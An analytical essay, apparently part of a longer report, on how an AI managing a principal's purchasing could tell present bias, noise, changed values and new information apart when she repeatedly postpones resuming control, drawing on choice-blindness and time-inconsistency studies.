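The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people cannot observe the processes behind their own choices through introspection. Researchers often cite experiments on "choice blindness" as support.

In the first of these experiments, by Johansson and colleagues, participants looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants failed to notice 87 percent of the swaps at the time, and 70 percent remained undetected after the experiment ended. Some participants explained their choice by citing features that only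 the rejected face had.

*Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that researchers compared the reasons participants gave for swapped and for genuine choices on measures such as certainty, specificity and emotionality, and found no significant difference. An AI therefore can't expect to recognise an invented reason by how hesitant or vague it sounds. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports that later studies found the same blindness in shopping choices, moral decisions and reports of symptoms.

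In a recent reply, *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants notice many more swaps than they mention. They point out that the earlier experiments counted a swap as unnoticed if the participant didn't mention it. In their own first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a screen, and the computer showed them the wrong photograph in eight of 30 rounds. Participants mentioned 56 percent of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later explained the swaps and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet, participants correctly identified 84 percent and wrongly picked few others. Their pupils had also widened more when the wrong photograph appeared, even in rounds where they said nothing, which suggests that they were not just reconstructing the swaps later.

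The swaps were probably easier to notice here than in the original experiment, since there was no sleight of hand and participants looked at the photograph for five seconds before they explained their choice. So the reply doesn't show that people noticed all the swaps in the older studies, but it does make it hard to conclude that participants who said nothing had missed the swap.

For Ana's AI, this is only partly reassuring. Ten of the 41 participants mentioned no swaps during the experiment but could identify most of the swaps later. Nine of these ten said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for choosing them. If Grassi and colleagues are right, these people knew what they had chosen, and gave false reasons because they had been asked for reasons and thought they should give some.

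Most of the reasons people give may still be true. The participants were explaining choices they hadn't made, usually between similar pictures that hardly mattered to them, whereas Ana really does want to wait and cares about her firm. But the experiments show that people can give fluent, sincere-sounding explanations that had nothing to do with their choices. That makes Ana's own account of her motives weak evidence, especially if her judgement has shifted as the job has come closer.

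### Changed answers and noise

Ana's answer might also change for no particular reason. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in things like years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past drinking. Each session had 60 choices, and six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, with the details reordered so that participants would not recognise them. The researchers analysed the answers of 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

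On average, people changed their answer to the same pair between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Nobody had given them new information about the patients, and two weeks is a short time to acquire new values.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session to estimate how much weight they gave each feature of the patients. Some people seemed to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case their earlier answers are probably the better guide. Or they may have been working out what they really thought, which would favour the later ones. The choices fit both explanations. Keswani and colleagues see this as a basic limit on learning preferences from choices alone, and recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

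The AI needs reasons because choices are ambiguous, but the choice blindness experiments suggest that reasons aren't very trustworthy either. Its best option is probably to rely on the parts of a reason that don't depend on introspection. For example, whether the supplier system is live doesn't depend on how well Ana understands her own wish to wait.

Asking her again on another day also helps with noise. Suppose Ana gives her usual answer four times out of five and, at random, the opposite answer otherwise. If the AI asks once, it will be misled 20 percent of the time. If it asks on three separate days and goes with the majority, that falls to about 10 percent. But this works only if her lapses are random. Present bias pushes her towards waiting whenever the job is due, so if the AI asked on three such days, it would get three requests to wait and become more confident without being better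 informed.

The kidney study can't show how common noise is in requests like Ana's. Its participants were members of the public making imaginary decisions, and their choices left them with no tiresome job to do. But the study does suggest that one changed answer, when the options are close, is poor evidence that a person's values have changed.

### Reasons that the AI supplies

An AI that asks about reasons can end up providing them. Suppose Ana asks for another month without saying why, and the AI agrees and asks whether it's because of the end of the quarter. Ana says yes, and the AI records "quarter end" as the reason for the extension.

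Ana may have had nothing in mind except that she didn't feel like reading contracts. The AI has access to the firm's calendar, so it suggested a reason that was true and timely, and agreeing was more comfortable than admitting she was reluctant. The note leaves out the AI's question, so anyone who reads it at month 7 will think Ana came up with the reason herself. The suggested reason may even pass a check more easily than one of her own would have, because the AI picked it from facts it could already confirm.

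The silent participants in Grassi and colleagues' experiment went along with something they knew was wrong because they thought it was part of the procedure. A suggested reason could have a similar effect, since Ana could infer from it that the AI expects a reason and will accept this one. She might then come to believe it. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people who are given the option they rejected sometimes like it more within seconds. These experiments didn't involve an AI or a delayed handback, so the mechanism seems plausible, but the strength of the effect on Ana is a guess.

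The obvious precaution is to ask an open question first and to keep Ana's own words, along with the question that prompted them. The AI should do this before it shows her the page from month 0. A list of acceptable grounds for an extension is also a list of suggestions, and someone looking for a reason to wait will naturally look there. (In the table Ana asked to see the page before the AI agrees, which still leaves time to ask her first.)

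The same thing can go wrong at month 0. If the AI drafts the page and proposes eight sensible grounds for extending, Ana may accept them all to get it over with, and at month 6 one of them is quite likely to apply. One care coordinator in the focus groups had seen a plan that a patient drew up with their mother, and could not tell which of them had given the instructions. Stephenson and colleagues' template has separate places for what the patient wants, what everyone has agreed and what the clinicians think. Ana's page could also separate her entries from the AI's suggestions. She could write her grounds first, and the AI could then ask her to make the vague ones more precise.

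Open questions don't always elicit much. One patient in the focus groups wanted many different questions to help find what was relevant. Ana might need prompting too, particularly if she has never thought about why she puts things off. But the questions need careful wording. Even "What has changed since you set the date?" implies that something has, whereas "Has anything changed?" at least makes it easy for her to say no.

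## Comparing earlier plans, present choices and choices about distant dates

Since Ana's account of her own motives is weak evidence, the AI could look at her choices instead. Her request is itself a choice, between resuming now and resuming next month, but any of the five causes can produce it. She made an earlier choice when she set the handback date, though, and the AI can ask her for one more, about dates that are still a long way off. That gives three questions:

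- Question A, at month 0: does Ana want to resume at month 6 or at month 7?
- Question B, at month 6: does she want to resume now or at month 7?
- Question C, at month 6: does she want to resume at month 12 or at month 13?

All three are about putting the same job off by one month, but they differ in when Ana answers and how close the job is when she does.

### Ana's answers under each cause

At month 0, none of the five Anas knows about an audit or has learned anything about the AI's buying, and β discounts both dates equally, so they all answer month 6. At month 6, they all answer month 7, since they are all asking for an extension. Only their answers to question C can differ.

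Resuming at month 12 leaves 12 months of benefit, and resuming at month 13 leaves 11. Present-biased Ana, with β at 0.5, values these options at 0.5 × (12 − 10) = 1 and 0.5 × (11 − 10) = 0.5, so she picks month 12. The Ana with the audit also picks month 12, and so does the Ana who wrongly believes the job will take only 8 units from next month on.

A lasting cause could lower v to −0.5, making control a monthly nuisance. Ana may have learned from the invoices that the AI buys much better than she does, or she may have come to dislike the work. Resuming at month 12 is then worth −0.5 × 12 − 10 = −16 and resuming at month 13 is worth −15.5, so she prefers to delay however far off the date is.

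| Cause | A | B | C | Values behind C (month 12, month 13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias (β = 0.5) | 6 | 7 | 12 | 1, 0.5 |
| Temporary circumstance (c = 14 in month 6 only) | 6 | 7 | 12 | 2, 1 |
| Mistaken forecast (she expects c = 8 from month 7) | 6 | 7 | 12 | 4, 3 |
| Lasting information (v = −0.5) | 6 | 7 | 13 | −16, −15.5 |
| Changed values (v = −0.5) | 6 | 7 | 13 | −16, −15.5 |

So question C separates causes tied to the present month from lasting causes, but it can't distinguish between the causes within either group.

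The question should let Ana answer "neither", because of the earlier example of a lasting cause, where v is 0.4. In that example she would rather never resume, but if she has to choose between two dates she picks the earlier one (−5.2 against −5.6), since she loses the 10 units either way and gains another 0.4 by resuming sooner. Present-biased Ana would still choose month 12, which is worth 1 to her, over never resuming, which is worth 0. The distant dates also have to come before month 14, because from then on even an Ana with no bias and no news would answer "neither".

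Careless answers can also produce some of these patterns. If Ana's situation hasn't changed, she should answer 6, now and 12. If she slips on each question one time in ten, she will answer 6, 7, 12 about 8 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9). The pattern 6, 7, 13 requires two slips, so she will give it less than 1 percent of the time.

### Three ways for two answers to agree

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, names each kind of agreement. Ana is time-consistent if A and B agree, meaning that she ranks months 6 and 7 the same way at month 0 and at month 6. Her preferences are stationary if B and C agree, meaning that on a given day she feels the same about a month's delay wherever it falls. They are time-invariant if A and C agree, meaning that she ranks dates six and seven months ahead the same way at month 0 and at month 6. Any two of these properties imply the third. For example,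 if A matches C and C matches B, A has to match B.

If Ana is present-biased, her present choice (B) is the odd one out, so her preferences are time-invariant but not stationary. If her values have changed, her earlier plan (A) is the odd one out, so her preferences are stationary but not time-invariant. She is inconsistent in both cases, so an AI that compared only her plan with her present choice could not tell the two cases apart.

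Comparing only B and C is no better. Suppose the audit had been in Ana's diary from the start. She would have answered 7 to question A, 7 to question B and 12 to question C. Her answers to B and C would differ even though she had kept to her plan. Sprenger (2015), in *Judging Experimental Evidence on Dynamic Inconsistency*, complains that most laboratory work relies on comparisons of this kind, with all the questions asked on one day. He calls such differences "hallmarks" of inconsistency, as distinct from inconsistency itself. A proper test requires asking about the same two dates twice, and he found relatively few studies that did this.

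Halevy's is one of them. His participants were first-year students at the University of British Columbia who came to economics tutorials every week anyway, so collecting a later payment cost them no extra trip. Each student chose between $100 at once and various amounts a week later, from $99 to $110, and then between $100 in four weeks and the same amounts in five. Four weeks later, the students chose again between $100 at once and a larger or smaller sum the week after. The amount at which a student switched to the later payment measured their impatience. A coin toss decided whether the original or the new choice about weeks 4 and 5 would count, so students had a reason to take both seriously. (Halevy's extra question, about now or next week, came at the start, whereas Ana's question C comes at the end. She can't answer his version at month 0, when there is nothing yet to hand back.)

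Of the 117 students Halevy analysed, 56 were time-consistent, meaning that they switched at the same amount both times. Of the other 61, 25 had stationary preferences, meaning that at the start they were exactly as impatient about today as about four weeks ahead. Their impatience changed later. If one-dollar differences are ignored, the share is 24 out of 47. Halevy's summary is that about half of the inconsistent students had stationary preferences. In a second experiment, 59 students didn't know they would choose again, and the share was lower, at 12 out of 34.

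A student with textbook present bias would be equally impatient about "now or next week" on both occasions, and more patient about the choice between weeks 4 and 5 while those weeks were still distant. Only 3 of the 117 students and 5 of the 59 fitted this pattern exactly, though the test is strict, since a difference of one dollar is enough to fail it. The direction of the changes is a looser test, but it also gives present bias only modest support. Among the 61 inconsistent students, 37 became more impatient as the date arrived and 24 became more patient, a split that could easily be due to chance.

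Some of those 37 may just have been short of money. Halevy notes that 25 students took the immediate $100 on every line of at least one list that offered it, and 18 of the 37 were among them. A student with an empty bank account in week 4 is in much the same position as Ana during the audit.

These percentages should not be applied to Ana, because the students were choosing between sums of money, and people show less present bias about money than about a tiresome job. Sprenger reports that two studies making this comparison directly found limited inconsistency over money and substantially more over effort and other consumption. Halevy doubts one of these results, because the participants made their first decisions about effort in a laboratory and their later ones online. Whoever is right, a person can depart from a plan in more than one way, and we need all three answers to tell which one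 occurred.

### Changes of mind without temptation

Casari and Dragone (2015), in *Choice Reversal without Temptation*, used a real chore in a design where temptation alone could not change anyone's mind. Students in Bologna came to three sessions, two weeks apart, for a fixed €30. Each had to listen to 20 minutes of annoying noise through headphones at one of the sessions. They ranked the possible dates for the noise at the first session, and those who hadn't yet heard it ranked the two remaining dates at the second.

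Unlike Ana, who loses a month's benefit when she waits, these students lost nothing by waiting. Anyone who discounts the future, whether or not their β is below 1, should therefore want the noise at the last session, and should still want that at the second session. Present bias strengthens this preference for delay and never reverses it.

Instead, about two thirds of the 161 students who completed the experiment wanted the noise straight away. Of the 90 who hadn't heard it at the first session, 46 (51 percent) gave answers that conflicted in some way. The closest comparison to Ana's questions A and B is between how these students ranked the second and third sessions beforehand and how they ranked them once the second session arrived. Twenty of the 90 (22 percent) reversed their ranking.

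Casari and Dragone think uncertainty probably explains much of this. On the day, a student knows whether twenty minutes of noise would be bearable, but can only guess how it will feel in two weeks. Of 114 students, 44 were willing to pay for the chance to revise their ranking later, which makes sense if they expected to learn something. In *Pre-commitment and Flexibility in a Time Decision Experiment*, however, Casari reports widespread demand for commitment and takes this to favour an explanation based on preferences over one based on uncertainty.

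Since the sessions paid the same and there was no penalty for waiting, many students may not have cared much which one they got, and a headache or a good book could have changed their choice. So the 22 percent figure can't be used to estimate how often a principal's plan would fail for harmless reasons. But Ana's choice between one month and the next is also close, so she too could easily change her answer without being tempted.

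### The snack study and a rival explanation

If people changed their minds only because of moods and accidents, we might expect about as many changes in one direction as in the other, so changes that go mostly one way look more like temptation.

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, found that people who changed their choice of snack almost always switched from fruit to something unhealthy. They offered 200 employees in Amsterdam free snacks to be delivered in a week, with a choice of apples, bananas, chocolate bars, crisps and nuts. About half chose fruit. A week later the researchers came back, claimed not to know what anyone had chosen, and let everyone choose again. This time only about 20 percent took fruit. Roughly 70 percent of those who had planned on fruit switched, compared with about 5 percent of those who had planned on something unhealthy.

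Read and van Leeuwen concluded that the switches were not explained by people failing to foresee how hungry they would be. They could check this because they made some visits just after lunch and others late in the afternoon. Present hunger did affect the plans. Among people choosing for a late afternoon, 22 percent planned on fruit if they were hungry when asked, compared with 44 percent if they had just eaten. (Ana's circumstances may have affected her answer to question A in the same way, since she gave it while rushing to open a second site.) But people who were asked at the same time of day on both visits switched too. Of the 37 who were asked after lunch and chose fruit to eat after a later lunch, 62 percent changed to something unhealthy, even though they could have predicted what they would want by noticing what they wanted when first asked.

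The study became a standard example of inconsistent preferences. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, show that people with consistent preferences could have produced its results. They imagine a population in which each person has a 20 percent chance of feeling gorged on the day. A gorged person prefers fruit by 5 units, while everyone else prefers the unhealthy snack by 1 unit.

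Someone who doesn't yet know how they will feel should order fruit, because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. Suppose that 38 percent of people are in this position and the other 62 percent already know. In advance, all of the uninformed choose fruit, and so do a fifth of the informed, which comes to 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2, or about 50 percent. On the day everyone knows, and only the gorged 20 percent choose fruit. About 30 percent of the population has switched from fruit to the unhealthy snack and nobody has switched the other way. (The working paper gives 38 percent for the switchers, but a fifth of the uninformed turn out to be gorged and keep their fruit.)

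The example works because the plan reflects how much each outcome matters, while the choices on the day show only how often each outcome occurs. Ana's plan could easily work the same way. Suppose a large contract has a 20 percent chance of coming up for renewal in month 6. If it does and she isn't in charge by then, she will lose an extra 4 units, so resuming on time is worth 8 and waiting is worth 3. Otherwise the month will be a little busy, with c at 12, so resuming on time is worth 6 and waiting is worth 7. At month 0, resuming at month 6 is worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.4 on average, and resuming at month 7 is worth 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 3 = 6.2. It is therefore sensible for her to set the date at month 6, even though there is an 80 percent chance that she will later ask, with good reason, to move it.

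An AI that served a thousand such principals would see a thousand plans for month 6 and about eight hundred requests to wait, and it could easily mistake this for present bias. Question C wouldn't correct the mistake, because with no particular news about months 12 and 13 these principals would say month 12, just as present-biased Ana does.

### How much a reversal can prove

That story is somewhat contrived, but Strack and Taubinsky prove that better data mostly wouldn't rule out others like it. They suppose that an analyst knows a person's complete ranking of the options in advance and exactly how often the person has each possible ranking on the day, as if the analyst had watched the same situation infinitely many times. In their model, a time-consistent person ranks the options in advance by average usefulness, with correct beliefs about what might happen.

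The theorem applies when the rankings on the day are single-peaked. This means that the options lie along a line, such as a calendar, and each ranking has one favourite, with options becoming less attractive the further they lie from it on either side. Any ranking of two options is single-peaked. When the theorem applies, the analyst can reject time consistency only if there is some pair of options that the person always ranks on the day in the opposite order to the plan. Strack and Taubinsky published a version with the same conclusion in 2026, adding that such stark reversals are rare in real data.

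For two options the reasoning is short. Say that on the handback date Ana prefers to resume at once with probability p, and that in those cases resuming is better by G. In all other cases waiting is better by L. At month 0 she prefers month 6 if

p × G > (1 − p) × L

which means that G must be more than (1 − p)/p times L. Her choices show which option she prefers but not by how much, so the analyst can always suppose that G is large enough. If she keeps to the date one time in five, G must be more than 4 times L, and in the snack example it was 5 times. If she keeps to it one time in a hundred, G must be more than 99 times L. Only when p is zero does no value of G work. Proving the same thing for longer lists of options is harder, and it can fail when the rankings are not single-peaked.

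The results of the snack study don't pass this test, because some people who had planned to take fruit still took it. Strack and Taubinsky say they know of no study of revised choices that passes it.

Ana's AI may be able to do better than their analyst, because it knows something about the stakes. If principals like her kept to the date only one time in a hundred, a harmless explanation would need a rare emergency that mattered 99 times as much as an ordinary month's delay, and an AI that had run the firm's purchasing for six months could probably say whether there was one. But it would be the AI's knowledge of the business that ruled the explanation out, and the record of choices would have contributed much less. (Strack and Taubinsky also show that inconsistency can be identified when people can put a price on the options.)

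Even if a reversal happened every time, we could not tell some of its possible causes apart. A time-consistent person in the model has correct beliefs, so someone who always wrongly expects next month to be easier also fails the test. The model also lets tastes vary with circumstances, so Ana would pass if she came to love her free mornings and had allowed for this at month 0.

### One set of data and many values of β

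The same difficulty affects attempts to measure the strength of someone's present bias. Strack and Taubinsky consider a person who must divide one unit of work between two dates. Asked in advance, the person splits it evenly. When the first date arrives, the person chooses to do 45 percent of it then, on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. These figures roughly match a real experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger. Doing less now than planned looks like present bias, and it seems possible to infer β from the 5-point shortfall.

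If x is the share of the work done on the first date, the best choice on that date satisfies

(γ − 1) × log[x/(1 − x)] = log[E(θ₂)/θ₁] + log β

Here γ measures how steeply the unpleasantness of work rises with the amount, θ₁ is how hard it is to work on the first date, and E(θ₂) is how hard the person then expects it to be on the second. A small x can come from a low β or from work happening to be hard on the first date. Averaging over many people rules out the second explanation only if the difficulty term averages to zero, which depends on what people learn and when.

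Suppose that difficulty is usually a little below its average and occasionally far above it, as with a job that mostly goes smoothly. If people learn only how hard the first date is, they will usually find it easier than they expected, and unbiased people would do more than half the work on that date. Only a strong bias would bring their share down to 45 percent. If they instead learn how hard the second date will be, the later work will usually look easier than they expected. Unbiased people would then leave more of the work for later, so hardly any bias is needed to explain why someone does only 45 percent on the first date.

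In the supplement to the published version, Strack and Taubinsky derive β for seven assumptions of this kind, each with two values of γ. All fourteen fit the data exactly:

| What the person learns about difficulty, and when | β if γ = 2 | β if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both dates on the first date; the two are unrelated and equally variable | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| The first date in advance, the second on the first date | 0.93 | 1.11 |
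| The second date in advance, the first on the first date | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| The first date on that date, the second only afterwards | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Both on the first date; the second equals the first times a random factor | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| The first date on that date; a hard first date predicts an even harder second | 1.53 | 8.17 |
| The first date on that date; a hard first date predicts a less hard second | 0.56 | 0.15 |

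A β of 8.17 would mean that people count today's effort at about an eighth of the same effort later, which is hard to believe. Strack and Taubinsky describe the assumptions as equally plausible, which a reader could fairly dispute. But even without the last two rows, the range runs from 0.41, a severe present bias, to 1.11, a slight bias the other way. Researchers have normally used the assumption in the first row. For the real experiment, Strack and Taubinsky calculate that any β between 0.66 and 1.12 fits the results, even after they discard the most extreme fifth of the individual estimates.

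This would matter less if people's circumstances hardly changed between the plan and the choice. We can test this by checking whether the same people reverse their plans on different occasions, as they should if a stable β is responsible. In a study of food choices by Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, the correlation between two occasions was between 0.2 and 0.33, so stable differences between people account for only 4 to 11 percent of the variation in how they revised their plans. For the experiment on effort, Strack and Taubinsky estimate at most 2 percent. Careless answers would also weaken these correlations, so news and changing circumstances don't explain all the remaining variation, but very little of the variation looks like the result of a fixed trait. If Ana moves one handback date, the AI therefore learns rather little about her stable traits.

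### Plans with conditions attached

Strack and Taubinsky's results depend on the analyst not seeing what happened between the plan and the choice. In the supplement, they contrast this with work in decision theory where the analyst can see it and people state in advance what they would choose in each situation. For snacks, the analyst would know how hungry the person was and what they had last eaten, and would have asked beforehand what they would want in each case. Consistency is then a much stricter requirement, because the choice has to match the plan for that exact situation.

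The page Ana filled in at month 0 is a small version of this. If the supplier system is live and she asks for month 7 anyway, the AI compares her request with her plan for that case, which was to resume, rather than with an average over everything that might have happened.

The unlisted cases still make an innocent explanation possible. In the story about the large contract, for instance, Ana chose month 6 in case the contract came up for renewal, which it probably wouldn't. If it didn't, a page that mentioned only the supplier system would make her look inconsistent. The AI could have prevented this by asking question A twice at month 0, once supposing the contract came up for renewal and once supposing it didn't. Ana would have answered month 6 for the first case and month 7 for the second. When the contract didn't come up and she asked for another month, her request would have matched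 her plan.

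## What repeated postponement shows

Suppose Ana has now asked for another month seven times in a row. These requests don't prove that she is procrastinating, although most people would think they do. With β at 0.5 and a constant effort of 10, naive Ana does make exactly seven requests. But if the effort varies from month to month, a person with no present bias can easily make as many.

### Waiting for a cheaper month

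Suppose each month has a one-in-four chance of being quiet. Ana needs 4 units of effort to take purchasing back in a quiet month and 10 in an ordinary one. At the start of each month she knows which kind it is, but not which kind the next will be.

If β is 1 and month 6 is ordinary, resuming at once is worth 18 − 10 = 8. If she waits for a quiet month, it will take four months on average to arrive, which loses her 4 units of benefit and saves her 6 units of effort. Waiting is therefore worth about 10, so she asks for another month. The 2 extra units are the option value of waiting, which is what a person gains from being free to wait until resuming takes less effort.

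If month 7 is ordinary too, she asks again for the same reason. The chance that months 6 to 12 are all ordinary is 0.75⁷, or about 13 percent. So of a thousand time-consistent principals in her position, about 130 would make at least seven requests in a row.

If naive Ana has a β of 0.6, then in an ordinary month 6, resuming is worth 0.6 × 18 − 10 = 0.8 and waiting is worth about 0.6 × 10 = 6, so she waits. In a quiet month 6, resuming is worth 6.8, so she resumes. Time-consistent Ana makes the same choices in month 6 and in every later month up to month 16, so an AI could watch either of them for most of a year without being able to tell which one it was working for.

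### Inferring β from when people finish a task

*Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) shows that this problem is very general, at least for tasks with a deadline. In the paper's model, a person can do a task once, in any of T periods. Doing it in period t brings a payoff y(t), which is negative if the task is a nuisance. Each payoff is an independent draw from the same distribution. The person knows the distribution and sees the current payoff before deciding, but not later ones. If the task is still undone after period T, she suffers a known penalty.

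An analyst tries to work out her β. He can't see the payoffs, but he knows her exact completion rate in each period, meaning the chance that she does the task then if she hasn't already. Assuming a single payoff distribution for all periods also helps him. Without that assumption, he could explain any record by supposing that the task takes no effort on some days and a lot on others, and that the chance of an effortless day always equals that day's completion rate.

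The person follows a cutoff rule, doing the task if y(t) is greater than v(t), the value she puts on waiting. For a sophisticated person with δ at 1,

v(t) = β × E[y(t+1), counted only if she does the task then] + P(she waits again) × v(t+1)

The second term doesn't need another β because v(t+1) already contains one. In the last period, v(T) is β times the penalty. A fully naive person uses the same formula, but when she predicts whether she will do the task next period, she uses a cutoff of v(t+1)/β because she expects to have no present bias by then.

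Heidhues and Strack prove that v never rises as the deadline approaches, whatever the person's β and however naive she is. With fewer periods left, she has fewer chances of a good payoff, so waiting is worth less and she accepts worse payoffs. Her completion rate therefore rises or stays level as the deadline approaches. We should expect a last-minute rush from anyone, although some earlier studies treated it as a sign of present bias.

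Heidhues and Strack prove the more surprising converse. For any completion rates that never fall and any β, some distribution of payoffs makes a sophisticated person with that β complete the task at exactly those rates. The same is true of a fully naive person if δ is below 1. They have no proof for partially naive people.

For example, someone has two days left to pay a fine, and failing to pay will cost her 5. The hassle of paying has three possible values, with probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 percent.

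| | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible hassle | 1, 4 or 6 | 1, 2 or 6 |
| Cost of waiting on day 2 | 5 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 |
| Pays on day 2 if the hassle is | 1 or 4 (70%) | 1 or 2 (70%) |
| Cost of waiting on day 1 | 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.1 | 0.5 × (0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 5) = 1.25 |
| Pays on day 1 if the hassle is | 1 (40%) | 1 (40%) |

Present bias makes the second person readier to wait, but her hassle is also lower, and the two differences cancel. This holds whether she is naive or sophisticated, because in both cases she correctly expects to accept the hassle on day 2 unless it is 6. An analyst who saw only the 40 and 70 percent figures would learn nothing about β.

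Heidhues and Strack's own example is a parking fine that a person must pay within thirty days, again with a penalty of 5. One person has a β of 1, and the other is sophisticated with a β of 0.8. Both draw their costs from log-normal distributions, which have many small values and a few very large ones. The second person's costs are typically lower, at about 1.6 compared with 2.7, and vary more. Their completion rates differ by less than half a percentage point in every period, and both are about 73 percent on the last day.

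### Estimates that miss a β of 1

Researchers who estimate β from completion times assume that the payoffs follow some standard distribution. Heidhues and Strack test what happens when that assumption is wrong. The person in their second example is time-consistent and has five periods to do a task, with payoffs spread evenly around zero. The analyst knows her exact completion rates, the mean and standard deviation of the payoffs, and that δ is 1, so he has to guess only the shape of the distribution.

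If the analyst correctly guesses that the distribution is uniform, he finds a β of 1, meaning no present bias. If he assumes a normal distribution, his best estimate is about 0.82. A logistic distribution gives 0.76, a Laplace distribution about 0.63, and an extreme value distribution, which is often chosen because it makes the calculations easy, about 0.56. So a person with no present bias can appear to have a severe one. The normal distribution also fits the completion rates so closely that, with real, noisy data, the analyst would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

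More data does not always improve the estimates. In a variant where the person is naive and has a true β of 0.9, the estimates eventually move further from the truth as the number of periods grows.

### What carries over to Ana

Ana gains something every month after she resumes control and loses something every month she waits, whereas someone who pays a parking fine is done with it. Heidhues and Strack exclude tasks like hers from their model. They warn against reading their result to mean that present bias can never be identified. They also note that when benefits start as soon as the task is done, a person may want to commit to an earlier deadline, which nobody in their model ever wants to do.

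*Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) has a model that is a closer match. It describes employees whose default pension contribution doesn't suit them. Each period, an employee either changes the contribution, which takes a randomly varying amount of effort, or suffers a small loss and faces the same choice again. There is no deadline, so waiting is equally attractive in every period, and the cutoff for how much effort an employee will accept never changes. The employees wait both because an easier moment may come and because they are present-biased.

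To apply this model to Ana, we assume that her effort is equally likely to be anything from 4 to 16 units, that each month of delay is as bad for her as 1 unit of effort, and that the arrangement has no end. Time-consistent Ana then resumes whenever the effort is below about 8.9, which gives her a 41 percent chance of resuming in any month. Sophisticated Ana with a β of 0.5 resumes only when it is below about 5.8, which lowers the chance to 15 percent.

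Seven requests in a row therefore have a probability of about 2.5 percent if Ana is time-consistent and 32 percent if she is present-biased. This would be good evidence of present bias if the AI could be sure that a month of control is worth 1 to her. But if it is worth only 0.13, a time-consistent Ana also has a 15 percent chance of resuming each month, and the seven requests are equally likely under either explanation. So a long series of requests can be evidence of present bias, but how strong it is depends on what the AI knows about her costs and benefits.

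The AI also has much less data than Heidhues and Strack's analyst. In a 2019 draft of their paper, they describe the analyst's ideal data as endless observations of one person in identical situations, or of a group of identical people. Ana takes purchasing back at most once, and her seven requests are a single history that many different completion rates could have produced.

### A falling chance of resuming

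No value of β makes the completion rate fall in Heidhues and Strack's model. If it does fall, at least one of their assumptions must be wrong, and the obvious candidate is that the payoffs come from the same distribution every period. So if Ana becomes less likely to resume as the months pass, the natural conclusion is that the job has become harder or that control has become worth less to her. (She may, for instance, have lost some of her skill at purchasing while the AI was doing it.)

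Some of this change occurs because her 24 months are running out. In the example with quiet months, time-consistent Ana has a 25 percent chance of resuming each month through month 19. From month 20, she gains nothing by resuming even in a quiet month, so her chance drops to zero, although neither the effort nor her monthly benefit has changed.

An AI provider with many customers could measure an actual completion rate, but it could easily misread a fall in that rate. Suppose half its principals have a 50 percent chance of resuming control each month and the other half have a 10 percent chance. In the first month, 30 percent of them resume. Those with the higher chance leave the group sooner, so the rate among those who remain is 24 percent in the second month and 19 percent in the third. The rate falls even though each person's chance of resuming is the same as before and control hasn't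 become less attractive to anyone.

### Forgetting and inertia

Heidhues and Strack exclude forgetting from their model and ask readers to imagine that the person gets a gentle reminder at the start of every period. Outside the model, people do forget, so a record of delay may show little more than forgetting.

The best-known field evidence on delay comes from *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006), which followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Monthly memberships renewed automatically until the member cancelled in person or by letter. Members paying close to full price kept their memberships for an average of 2.31 full months after their last visit, at a cost of $187. One in five kept theirs for at least four months.

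DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate how much delay waiting for a convenient day could justify. They assume that on one day in five, cancelling would be no more than $10 worth of trouble for a member. Each day of delay wastes about $2.33, a thirtieth of a $70 fee. If she is willing to cancel when the trouble is worth $10, she waits no more than four days on average for a suitable day. If she holds out for an easier day, she can save at most $10, which justifies an average wait of no more than 4.3 days. A time-consistent member should therefore cancel within about four days on average, but these members took more than two months.

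The same argument works for Ana, even if the AI knows only roughly how many units the job takes her. Suppose it knows that the job takes 6 units or less in one month in five, and never less than 4. Waiting instead of doing the job in a 6-unit month could save her at most 2 units, or two months of benefit, so her average delay should be no more than four months. She has waited seven, but that is only one delay, and up to about a fifth of time-consistent people in her position would wait that long by chance.

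DellaVigna and Malmendier also tried present bias. A sophisticated member with a β of 0.8 should cancel within about five days, whereas a naive one with a β of 0.7 would produce both the average delay and the share of members who took four months or more. (This fit fails if the trouble of cancelling varies much more from day to day than they assumed, which is Heidhues and Strack's point again.)

Members who had forgotten to cancel would also have left a gap of this kind. DellaVigna and Malmendier mostly set that explanation aside because it doesn't account for two other facts. Members on the expensive monthly contract paid more than $17 per visit when they could have bought a pass for $10 per visit, and people interviewed in a shopping centre expected to go to the gym 9.5 times a month, about twice as often as the members in the data went. The explanations DellaVigna and Malmendier favour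 are overconfidence about one's future self-control and about one's future efficiency. For Ana, these would be naive present bias and a mistaken forecast, so even this rich set of data can't rule out two of the five causes.

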